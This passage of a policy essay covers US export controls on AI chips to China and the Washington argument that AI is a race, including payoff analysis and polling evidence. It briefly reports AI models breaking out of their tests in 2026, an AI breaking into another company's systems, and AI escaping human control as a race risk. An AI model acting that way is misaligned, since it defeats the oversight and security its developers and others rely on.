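In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition about links. It also began to measure performance density, a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres, so that buyers couldn't get around the rules with many small chips. A lower band of restrictions began at a score of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips scoring at least 1,600. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 and had an area of 814 square millimetres, which gave it a density of 2.9. The chip was poor for training large models, but its fast memory made it good at running them.

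The 2023 update also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, to stop chips reaching China through them. Biden's last and broadest rule, in January 2025, covered most of the world. Close allies could buy freely, China and other adversaries remained shut out, and most other countries faced a cap on their purchases. The standard cap was a total performance score of 790 million through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which score 15,800 each.

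Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that the rule was meant to balance controlling the technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage for deals with other countries. The rule also restricted where companies could store the weights of advanced models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

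### Halts and resumptions

| Date | Change | China's access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad rules on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New thresholds end sales of the A800 and H800 | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Global rule with national caps, withdrawn in May | Little changed |
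| April 2025 | Government halts sales of the H20 | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Government promises licences for the H20 | Looser |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Government allows sales of the H200, case by case | Looser |
| December 2026 | Congress prepares to ban sales of Blackwell-class chips | Tighter, if it becomes law |

Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion after Washington halted H20 sales to China in April 2025. When Washington reversed the decision in July, Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, and Nvidia stopped making it (Brookings' *Ball game's over*). The H200, which Trump allowed that December, has a performance score nearly seven times the H20's. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the government takes 25% of the proceeds, and that the licensing rule of January 2026 attached security and supply conditions. The rule's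 upper limit is a score of 21,000, well below the scores of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

Supporters and opponents of selling AI chips to China both say they want to win a race with it. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott said there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and concluded that chips must not reach China (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had defended the H20 sales of July 2025 as a way to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, also defined winning as the world running on American technology.

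The two positions differ on what wins the AI race. Selling any chips to China is a mistake if the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, but if AGI is far off and market share matters more, refusing to sell gives customers to Huawei. A practical weakness of the argument for selling is that it needs China to cooperate, and a government determined to become self-sufficient won't let its companies depend on foreign chips just because they are good. Lutnick's remark angered Chinese officials, and their internet regulator soon banned all purchases of Nvidia chips.

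*U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) attributes the looser policy to fear of China's controls on rare earths, metals that American industry and defence depend on, so the race argument may not be the main reason for it. The dates fit this explanation. China restricted rare earths in April 2025 and much more broadly that October, and Washington loosened its chip policy in July and December.

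In February 2026, the administration withdrew a draft rule that would have further restricted chip sales worldwide, according to Tech Policy Press. But it later restricted sales to Chinese companies' operations outside China, as the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Demystifying America's Chips War With China* describes.

### Smuggling, rented chips and distillation

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that the company's best chips were reaching China illegally. At the December hearing, he told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026)). Much of the inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Huang said he had known that Megaspeed was under government investigation since 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang maintains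 that Nvidia followed the rules.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because good records exist only for smuggling attempts that failed. The bureau responsible for catching smugglers was also losing staff in 2025 and had a backlog of licence applications, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025).

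Chinese developers can also rent American chips in data centres abroad. Scott mentioned Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. This has been hard to stop because the controls mainly cover where chips are shipped, and renting a chip doesn't move it. In November 2026 the US government proposed limits on remote use, which Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, called good and overdue. That month Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reported that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian companies, while documents showed that the administration had approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies.

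Chip controls do even less to stop distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The practice is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official says the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people who know the Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

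### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the president. Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access to advanced chips, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines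 in China.

Congress passes a defence bill every year, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law, but they had not done so by early December. A similar measure failed in 2025 after Nvidia and the White House opposed it. Lawmakers told Reuters that a scandal had improved the odds this time (Reuters, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). The scandal concerned Huang's past relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence, a suspicion he disputes. But the push to add the three measures to the bill began before the scandal, and Beijing denounced that push in July (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

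### The effect on China

The controls have limited China's computing power. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* finds that they keep the total in Chinese AI data centres substantially below the American level, and that leading Chinese developers repeatedly name computing power as a main constraint. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026, according to The Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*. The newsletter, which is hostile to Biden's policy, presents this as proof that the controls created a Chinese industry. But the four largest American spenders are probably putting more than $400 billion into computing equipment this year, over thirty times Huawei's figure. Chinese companies also buy from other suppliers, and prices differ, but accounting for both is unlikely to close the gap.

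The gap between the best models is much smaller. The American and British institutes tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found a gap of four to eight months. This is partly because extra computing power brings diminishing returns in training, and distillation and efficient engineering also help a follower. Computing power matters more directly for running many copies of a model, so the controls may have a larger effect as AI agents do more of the research.

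Critics often cite DeepSeek as proof that the controls failed. Phenomenal World argues that DeepSeek either didn't need American chips or got them illegally, and that the policy failed in both cases. But DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. If that report is complete, V3 is evidence that the first threshold was badly designed, but it provides little evidence about the later ones. American officials and journalists have suspected that DeepSeek also used smuggled chips.

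A more serious objection is that the controls push China to make its own chips. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* accepts that the controls gained time but argues that they also produced a Chinese industry independent of the West. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) adds that American companies lose sales, and supports only controls aimed at the Chinese military. But China was seeking self-sufficiency long before 2022, and since 2025 Beijing itself has kept Nvidia out of much of the Chinese market. The controls on equipment also make it harder for China to produce advanced chips. In late 2024 the best Chinese chips were about five years behind, according to Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024). Tech Policy Press still puts TSMC far ahead, although it expects Chinese work on new manufacturing methods to narrow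 the gap. Overall, the controls have probably strengthened China's push for self-sufficiency and also made that goal more difficult to reach.

### Governance or acceleration

The chip controls are governance in their legal form, and stronger than most of the measures adopted since 2023, because they are binding, can stop a sale in advance, and put companies that break them at risk of criminal charges. The law behind them is also the likely basis for the block on Anthropic's Fable 5. Chip tracking could help catch smugglers and also support a future agreement to limit AI training, which would need some way to know where the chips are.

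Export controls on AI chips are meant to keep the United States ahead, and they may not reduce the world's total computing power much. AI chips have been scarce for years, so a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China will probably go to an American data centre instead. The supply conditions in the January 2026 rule reflect the same reasoning, since they are meant to keep sales to China from leaving American customers short. The controls therefore slow Chinese developers and may slightly speed up American ones, who already build the most capable models. They also give Beijing a reason to distrust any American proposal for joint limits.

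Supporters who worry about catastrophe reasonably reply that a country needs a large lead to be able to pause when a model looks dangerous. That would make the controls necessary for caution, but only if the leading country is willing to use its lead this way. The evidence so far is discouraging. When Trump postponed his order on testing models in May 2026, he said it might endanger the lead over China.

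## The argument in Washington that AI is a race

The race argument is that the United States must build AI faster, or regulate it less, because otherwise China will get ahead. People in Washington were making this argument five years before ChatGPT came out. The fullest history of it is *When the chips are down*, a 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, who consider the race overstated. Liu wrote an article based on the study for Transformer, which Hashim edits and Open Philanthropy largely funds.

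### The first years

In 2017 China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technologists and defence contractors took notice. That November Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, predicted that China would dominate the AI industries by 2030, according to *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025). Sam Altman told American intelligence officials the same year that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

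Other companies used the argument to oppose regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the notes Mark Zuckerberg prepared for a 2018 Senate hearing, which warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The AI Now Institute found industry and security officials making the same case against antitrust and privacy rules.

Defence suppliers used the race argument to ask for business. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was far outspending the United States on AI. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022. The Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI, so it is hard to say how much of this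 growth the lobbying caused.

The argument that AI is a race predates the surge of attention, but after ChatGPT more people in Washington began to think of AGI as the goal of that race.

### People who feared AGI

Some of Joe Biden's officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage over all others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's top officials had come back to China.

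Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this view in "Situational Awareness", a long essay published in June 2024. He expected AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and thought superintelligence would determine which country dominated the world. He therefore wanted about a trillion dollars' worth of computing and power capacity built in the United States. He also took the risk of losing control of AI seriously, and argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous moment to work on safety, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests in chips, data centres and energy companies. Transformer reports that the fund manages over $1.5 billion, so he now has a large financial interest in the build-out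 he recommended.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic reasoned similarly. In his July 2023 Senate testimony, he warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" from AI within two to three years and argued that a pause would hand power to America's adversaries. In 2024 he proposed that democracies build AI quickly together, deny their rivals the best chips, and offer other countries a share of the benefits for joining them. Karnofsky had worried that people would hear about AI's power and miss the warning, but Aschenbrenner and Amodei gave the warning themselves and still concluded that their side must lead.

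That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further and called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Fear of AGI was probably not the only motive, since one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, also advised the head of Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts. The recommendation had no legal force, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) noted the following summer in *Against racing to AGI* that governments were still investing relatively little in frontier models.

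### Companies that wanted contracts or lighter rules

The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". In March, companies sent the government suggestions for a national AI plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and used it to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and looser copyright rules for training data. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to deploying AI, and warned that an energy shortage might drive developers abroad.

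At Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, some witnesses portrayed regulating AI as a Chinese approach. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes the head of the company DeepMedia AI, who cautioned senators against adopting China's rules. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that California's SB 1047 would let China take the lead. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, later made much the same argument against state AI laws in general.

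These companies agree that AI is a race but draw very different conclusions from it. Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology abroad, while Anthropic, which doesn't sell chips, wants tighter controls on them. Most have concluded that the country needs whatever would help their own business, so a company's use of the race argument is very weak evidence that the race is real. The companies may still be sincere, since people easily believe what suits them, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which regulates its own models.

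Some of the companies have also become military suppliers. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that in 2025 the Pentagon gave awards with a $200 million ceiling to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

### Officials who wanted market dominance

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The order is unlikely to have held companies back that much, since its main requirement for developers was to file reports.

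Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology, and this goal doesn't depend on AGI. If AI is mainly a product, a country wins the race by selling more of it. According to Transformer, his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea that AGI would arrive soon harmful and all but disproved. That judgment looks weaker now, since some researchers think AGI has already arrived.

The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*, begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres, pressure on states not to regulate AI, more use of AI in government, especially the military, and exports of American AI to allies. It also includes some safety measures, such as work by the government's testing centre on the national security risks of frontier models.

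AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a race for military supremacy from a race for markets, and notes that the plan doesn't specify which one it means. The two races justify different risks. A country might accept a lot of danger to avoid permanent domination by a rival, but it would be foolish to accept the same danger for a larger share of cloud computing sales, since the runner-up in that market can still do well and catch up later.

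Several of the officials also had ties to companies with a stake in the outcome. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, Michael Kratsios had worked at Scale AI, and Sacks had invested in several AI companies. Phenomenal World traces the emphasis on exports partly to technology companies that could no longer profit from chip restrictions.

Days after the US plan's release, Beijing published its own, which called for international cooperation and common standards, according to The Loop's *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*. At a conference in Shanghai that week, a Chinese participant told an American researcher that the US plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

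Trump has kept to the argument since. In September 2026, as public warnings about AI reached their peak, he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promised to stay ahead of China. But the Wall Street Journal had reported that spring that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side.

### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two philosophers who oppose racing, identify four assumptions behind the case for it: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate every rival; a country's security depends on who gets that advantage; and a rival is already racing or is likely to start.

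Supporters add that a slower pace would delay safety research too, because researchers need powerful models to study and will increasingly need AI's help. A small lead could also grow quickly if AI begins to speed up its own development.

There is evidence that China's government wants to lead in AI. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology, and urged officials to master advanced chips. Williams (2025) describes Chinese cities and companies working out how to follow such orders, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes a long-running effort to speed civilian technology to the Chinese military. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have said they want to build AGI. McBride, in *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, worries more that China will be first to use AI throughout its economy.

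An American official can find the race argument persuasive without being sure that China is racing. Governments can hide large projects, and a country that waits for proof may wait too long. If a needless race would waste some money and add some risk, while losing a real one would mean permanent subordination, racing looks prudent.

### The evidence on China

China's public documents don't describe a race to AGI. Its most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry and never mentions AGI. The five-year plan released in March 2026 contains only a promise to "explore development paths" for AGI. Transformer adds that the government has not made a concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project would need. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion from investors and a stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion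 into OpenAI.

Some of this may reflect a shortage of chips and money rather than a lack of ambition, and public plans would be a poor guide to a secret project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that researchers still moved between countries and many developers still published their models, which would be unlikely in a real race. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons, which is at least a small step towards the secrecy of a real race.

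Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in an earlier paper that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. On the public evidence, he is probably right. China is competing hard in AI, but it does not seem to have started a state project to reach AGI first.

### The payoffs of racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, although both would be better off if they cooperated. They then change the payoffs to reflect their objections. Each pair below lists the first country's payoff, then its rival's.

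| | Racing view | With the risks of a race added | With doubts about a decisive advantage as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the first country races | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

On the racing view, a country should race whatever its rival does. Racing gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races too.

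If both sides race, the payoff falls to 1 because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. AI could escape human control, a small group could use obedient AI to seize power, or one country could attack another to stop it from getting AGI first. Rapid disruptions could overwhelm a society, or people could gradually hand over power to AI. Making AI do what its developers intend would solve only the first of these problems. A race makes even that harder, because developing models twice as fast leaves half as much time to learn from each generation. A test that finds a model too dangerous is of little use if the pressure to compete keeps its developer from stopping.

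The payoff for racing alone falls to 3 because a decisive advantage might require a very large lead, and a rival that is behind can copy methods, steal a model or sabotage a data centre.

Even with the final payoffs, racing never does worse than holding back. The two choices tie if the rival holds back, and racing yields 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The case against racing therefore also depends on the claim that restraint makes the rival less likely to race.

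Suppose the rival races with probability p if the first country races, and with probability q if it holds back. Racing is then worth 3 − 2p on average and restraint is worth 3 − 3q, so restraint is better when q is less than two-thirds of p. If a rival would be 90% likely to race in response to racing, restraint is better only if it lowers that probability below 60%. With the racing view's original payoffs, the probability would have to fall below about 27%. These percentages are illustrative, because the payoffs are only meant to rank the outcomes. Much of the disagreement is about how far one government's restraint would influence the other. The philosophers also allow that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, in which case a country might do better to hold back even if its rival was certain to race.

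To make restraint more attractive to a rival, they favour agreements backed by verification and sanctions. They are less sure about deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposed that states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt at superintelligence. If cyberattacks stopped working, that threat would depend on missile strikes between nuclear powers. The proposal shows that even Schmidt and Wang, who had been two of the most prominent people warning about China's progress, did not favour an unlimited race.

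Rendall and colleagues reply to Aschenbrenner's argument for a healthy lead. For that strategy to work, they argue, China would have to let the United States pull ahead without attacking first. Washington would then have to be able to impose a safety regime on a nuclear power without unacceptable losses, and be willing to use its lead for safety. They see little sign of that willingness in the Trump administration. They also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home. They would rather have the United States share safety methods with its rivals, as it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

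### The race as a reason not to regulate

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that the race is real and asks whether deregulation would help win it. He calls the policy of giving up oversight for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". The policy makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, if rules slow developers significantly, and if winning the race improves security more than weak oversight harms it.

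Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead is strong. On a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability fell 280-fold in two years, which also helps those who are behind. The government tests of 2026 found somewhat larger gaps, but still less than a year. In ordinary competition, such a short lead isn't worth giving up safety rules for, though it might be to someone who expects AI to improve itself so fast that a few months decide everything.

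He also argues that good rules needn't slow innovation, though much of the research on this question concerns environmental regulation. Experience with AI so far supports him, since neither the EU's rules for AI models nor SB 53 seems to have slowed the largest developers. But these rules are light, and a licensing system or a compulsory pause would cause delays that its supporters would have to justify.

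On security, Abiri points out that weak oversight also makes it easier for hostile states and criminals to get dangerous AI, which they could use for cyberattacks soonest and for biological weapons later. The Trump administration accepted a small part of this argument when it set up its scheme for testing models' hacking ability.

Abiri finds a milder version of the same policy in China. In July 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, but kept its censorship rules and security assessments. Beijing's reasons are harder to establish than Washington's because it makes such decisions in private.

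The race argument has had mixed success against particular American rules. Governor Newsom gave other reasons for vetoing SB 1047. Senator Ted Cruz wanted to beat China through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations", but the Senate rejected the moratorium on state laws. The argument's clearest success came in May 2026, when Trump postponed his order on testing models.

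### The atomic gap and the missile gap

The United States has twice before raced against a rival that wasn't racing. In 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilárd warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. German scientists had been the first to split the atom, so the fear was reasonable. But in 1942 Germany decided against a full-scale programme, partly because a bomb would come too late to affect the war. The Americans went ahead with the Manhattan Project, which at its peak took 0.4% of national output. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist to do so, and the project continued after Germany surrendered.

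In the late 1950s, American intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked seventy hours a week on how to deter a surprise attack. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, against about forty American missiles. By then the United States was building up its own force.

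Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. This history suggests that a government should find out what its rival is doing before starting to race, and keep checking afterwards, but it doesn't prove that China is not racing.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because China's abilities are real. Germany had no serious bomb programme and the Soviet Union had four missiles, but Chinese companies release models only months behind the best American ones. If Americans are making a similar mistake now, it is about the Chinese government's intentions.

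Fear of a rival also speeds up AI less than it sped up the atomic bomb. Without the fear of Hitler, the United States might have built nuclear weapons years later, because nobody but the government would have paid for them. American companies, by contrast, are already racing one another to build AI. Business investment in computers and data centres has risen above its old norm by about 1.2% of national output, three times the Manhattan Project's peak share. If Washington stopped believing in a race with China, most of that spending would probably continue, but officials would lose one of their main reasons for leaving the companies unregulated and for refusing joint limits with Beijing.

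## What attention caused and what would have happened anyway

If companies would have kept building data centres without any fear of China, other developments of these years might also have happened without the surge of attention. Four questions help judge whether a development depended on it: whether it began before the surge, what reasons the decision-makers gave, whether countries and companies that worried less about AGI acted differently, and whether another cause would have produced the same result.

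### Dates and stated reasons

Dates are most useful for ruling out causes. The export controls, the race argument and the EU's plan for an AI law all came before ChatGPT, so the surge may have changed them but did not start them. The White House had also published a forerunner to Biden's executive order, the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", in 2022. The blueprint was not legally enforceable, as the polling group America's New Majority Project points out, but it dealt with privacy and discrimination, which were also the subject of much of the later order.

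State legislators were also proposing AI bills before 2023. *How New Issues Become Polarized* counts more than 150 state bills on AI and algorithms between 2019 and 2022. VCU RISE, a research institute in Virginia, counts 888 AI bills from 2019 to 2024, including 132 in 2023 and 470 in 2024. That leaves 286 for 2019 to 2022, or about 72 a year, so the 2024 total was more than six times the earlier annual average. Most of the bills concerned how government agencies or companies use AI, and few resembled SB 1047. LexisNexis' *ChatGPT Draws State Lawmakers' Attention to AI* attributes lawmakers' interest to ChatGPT itself, which had more than 30 million users within two months of its release.

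The reasons officials gave changed over the period. In 2023 they often cited warnings: Sunak quoted the extinction statement, and members of the European Parliament answered the pause letter. In 2025 American officials mostly cited China. By 2026 the usual reason was something an AI model had done, such as finding security flaws or breaking into another company's systems. The 2023 warnings therefore explain the early measures better than they do the later ones.

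Reasons that mention China need extra caution because they are politically useful. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

### Comparisons and substitutes

Companies can spend heavily on AI without talking about AGI. Meta talks about superintelligence more than Amazon does but expects to spend about a third less in 2026. Meta's spending is much higher relative to its revenue, though, so belief in AGI may still influence how much it spends. That belief may also influence the other companies' spending indirectly, because some of their largest customers are developers trying to build AGI.

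Safety frameworks followed concern about AGI, since the developers that had talked about AGI for years wrote theirs before the Seoul summit. The Seoul commitments probably made the most difference to companies that had been less worried, such as Amazon and Microsoft.

A country can regulate AI without much fear of it, as China has. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* surveyed students at elite Chinese universities and found that 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, yet only 6% opposed government regulation. But China's rules for generative AI centre on censorship and security assessments, whereas the EU's code and SB 53 deal with loss of control. Fear of AGI seems to affect what a country's rules cover more than whether it has rules.

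Ordinary politics explains some of the variation among U.S. states. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* finds that one group of states active in proposing AI bills has Democratic-leaning electorates and young populations.

Other causes could have produced much of the regulation of AI products. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that AI matured while people around the world were paying far more attention to how consumer technology affects society. Legislators who had spent years on privacy and social media would probably have moved on to regulating chatbots and deepfakes even if nobody had warned that AI could cause human extinction.

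In the summer of 2026, models broke out of their tests. Those incidents would have led to demands for frontier-model rules in California even without the earlier warnings, but a new law would have taken time. SB 53 took effect 23 months after Wiener introduced SB 1047. A campaign that began in July 2026 and moved at the same speed would have produced a law in force around June 2028. By this estimate, the warnings brought the law forward by about two and a half years. The gain could be smaller, since legislators tend to move faster after a real incident.

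### Experiments on messages about risk

Randomised experiments partly get around the missing counterfactual, because they assign messages at random. The largest such study of extinction warnings, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short summaries, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

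The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question, the effect was too weak to rule out chance. The headlines did not consistently make people worry less about present harms, such as bias and job losses, which every group considered more likely than catastrophe. So talk of extinction probably didn't crowd out support for other AI rules, as some critics had feared it would.

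People's beliefs about AI can change without changing their support for laws. In a separate American experiment in May 2024, about 3,000 people read either a short definition of AI or the definition and a mock news article of about 400 words. An article on AI's risks raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, and an article on AI's benefits did not lower it. Both articles covered everyday matters such as jobs, health care and education, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of extinction warnings.

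Longer discussion may have larger effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if AI develops unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. But the survey had no control group, and an audience with an initial median of 50% is not representative of the general public.

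Extinction is also a poor subject for getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw several sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. Trippenbach, Scala and their colleagues work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and a ranking can't show that the lowest message has no effect. The paper also found that search interest in "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, and rose only in August 2025, after press stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

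Sunak announced a summit within days of the extinction statement. The warnings of 2023 therefore seem to have worked mainly by persuading officials directly, and only slightly through public pressure.

### Experiments and polls on the race

There is much less experimental evidence on messages about an AI race. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes an experiment from before ChatGPT. All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read an article in which a security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead. Others read that the race could cause a catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or the physicist Stephen Hawking.

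The article about staying ahead had little effect. This may be because even the control group had already read about the race, so the experiment measured only the effect of hearing more. The version with Musk's warning lowered agreement that the country should invest more in military AI by 27%, but the version with Hawking's had no clear effect. Both articles warned of war, so the finding looks fragile. Many people also saw no conflict between the two policies, since 29% of those who wanted cooperation with China also wanted more military investment.

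Polls suggest that mentioning a rival changes some answers. In a Gallup survey, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39% supported it, but opinion changed when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building them (Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025)). America's New Majority Project found that the threat of Chinese leadership weakened support for restricting AI, although rapid development remained a minority position.

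Americans want their country to lead in AI, but they tend to choose safety when pollsters make them pick between the two. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public's view of leadership broadly matches the White House's. In June 2026, only 22% told Pew Research Center (2026) that American leadership in AI was not too or not at all important. However, most voters in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar result from a poll commissioned by creative organisations that want protection from AI. Public opinion therefore doesn't explain why Washington has often made the opposite choice.

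### Public attention and lawmakers

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) is the most careful study of whether politicians follow the public on AI. It covers 4.9 million public tweets about AI and 1,477 from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. One of its methods, in its simplest form, fits the equation Cₜ = a + bCₜ₋₁ + cPₜ₋₁ + eₜ, where C is Congress's attention to AI, P is the public's, t is the period, and e is what the equation leaves unexplained. If c is clearly above zero, the public's attention in one period helps predict Congress's attention in the next, beyond what Congress's own recent attention predicts.

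Public attention predicted attention in Congress only for AI in general and for its economic side, not for its ethics. Schiff warns that the method can only suggest causation, because both groups may be reacting to the same news. The data also predate the surge and measure tweets rather than legislation.

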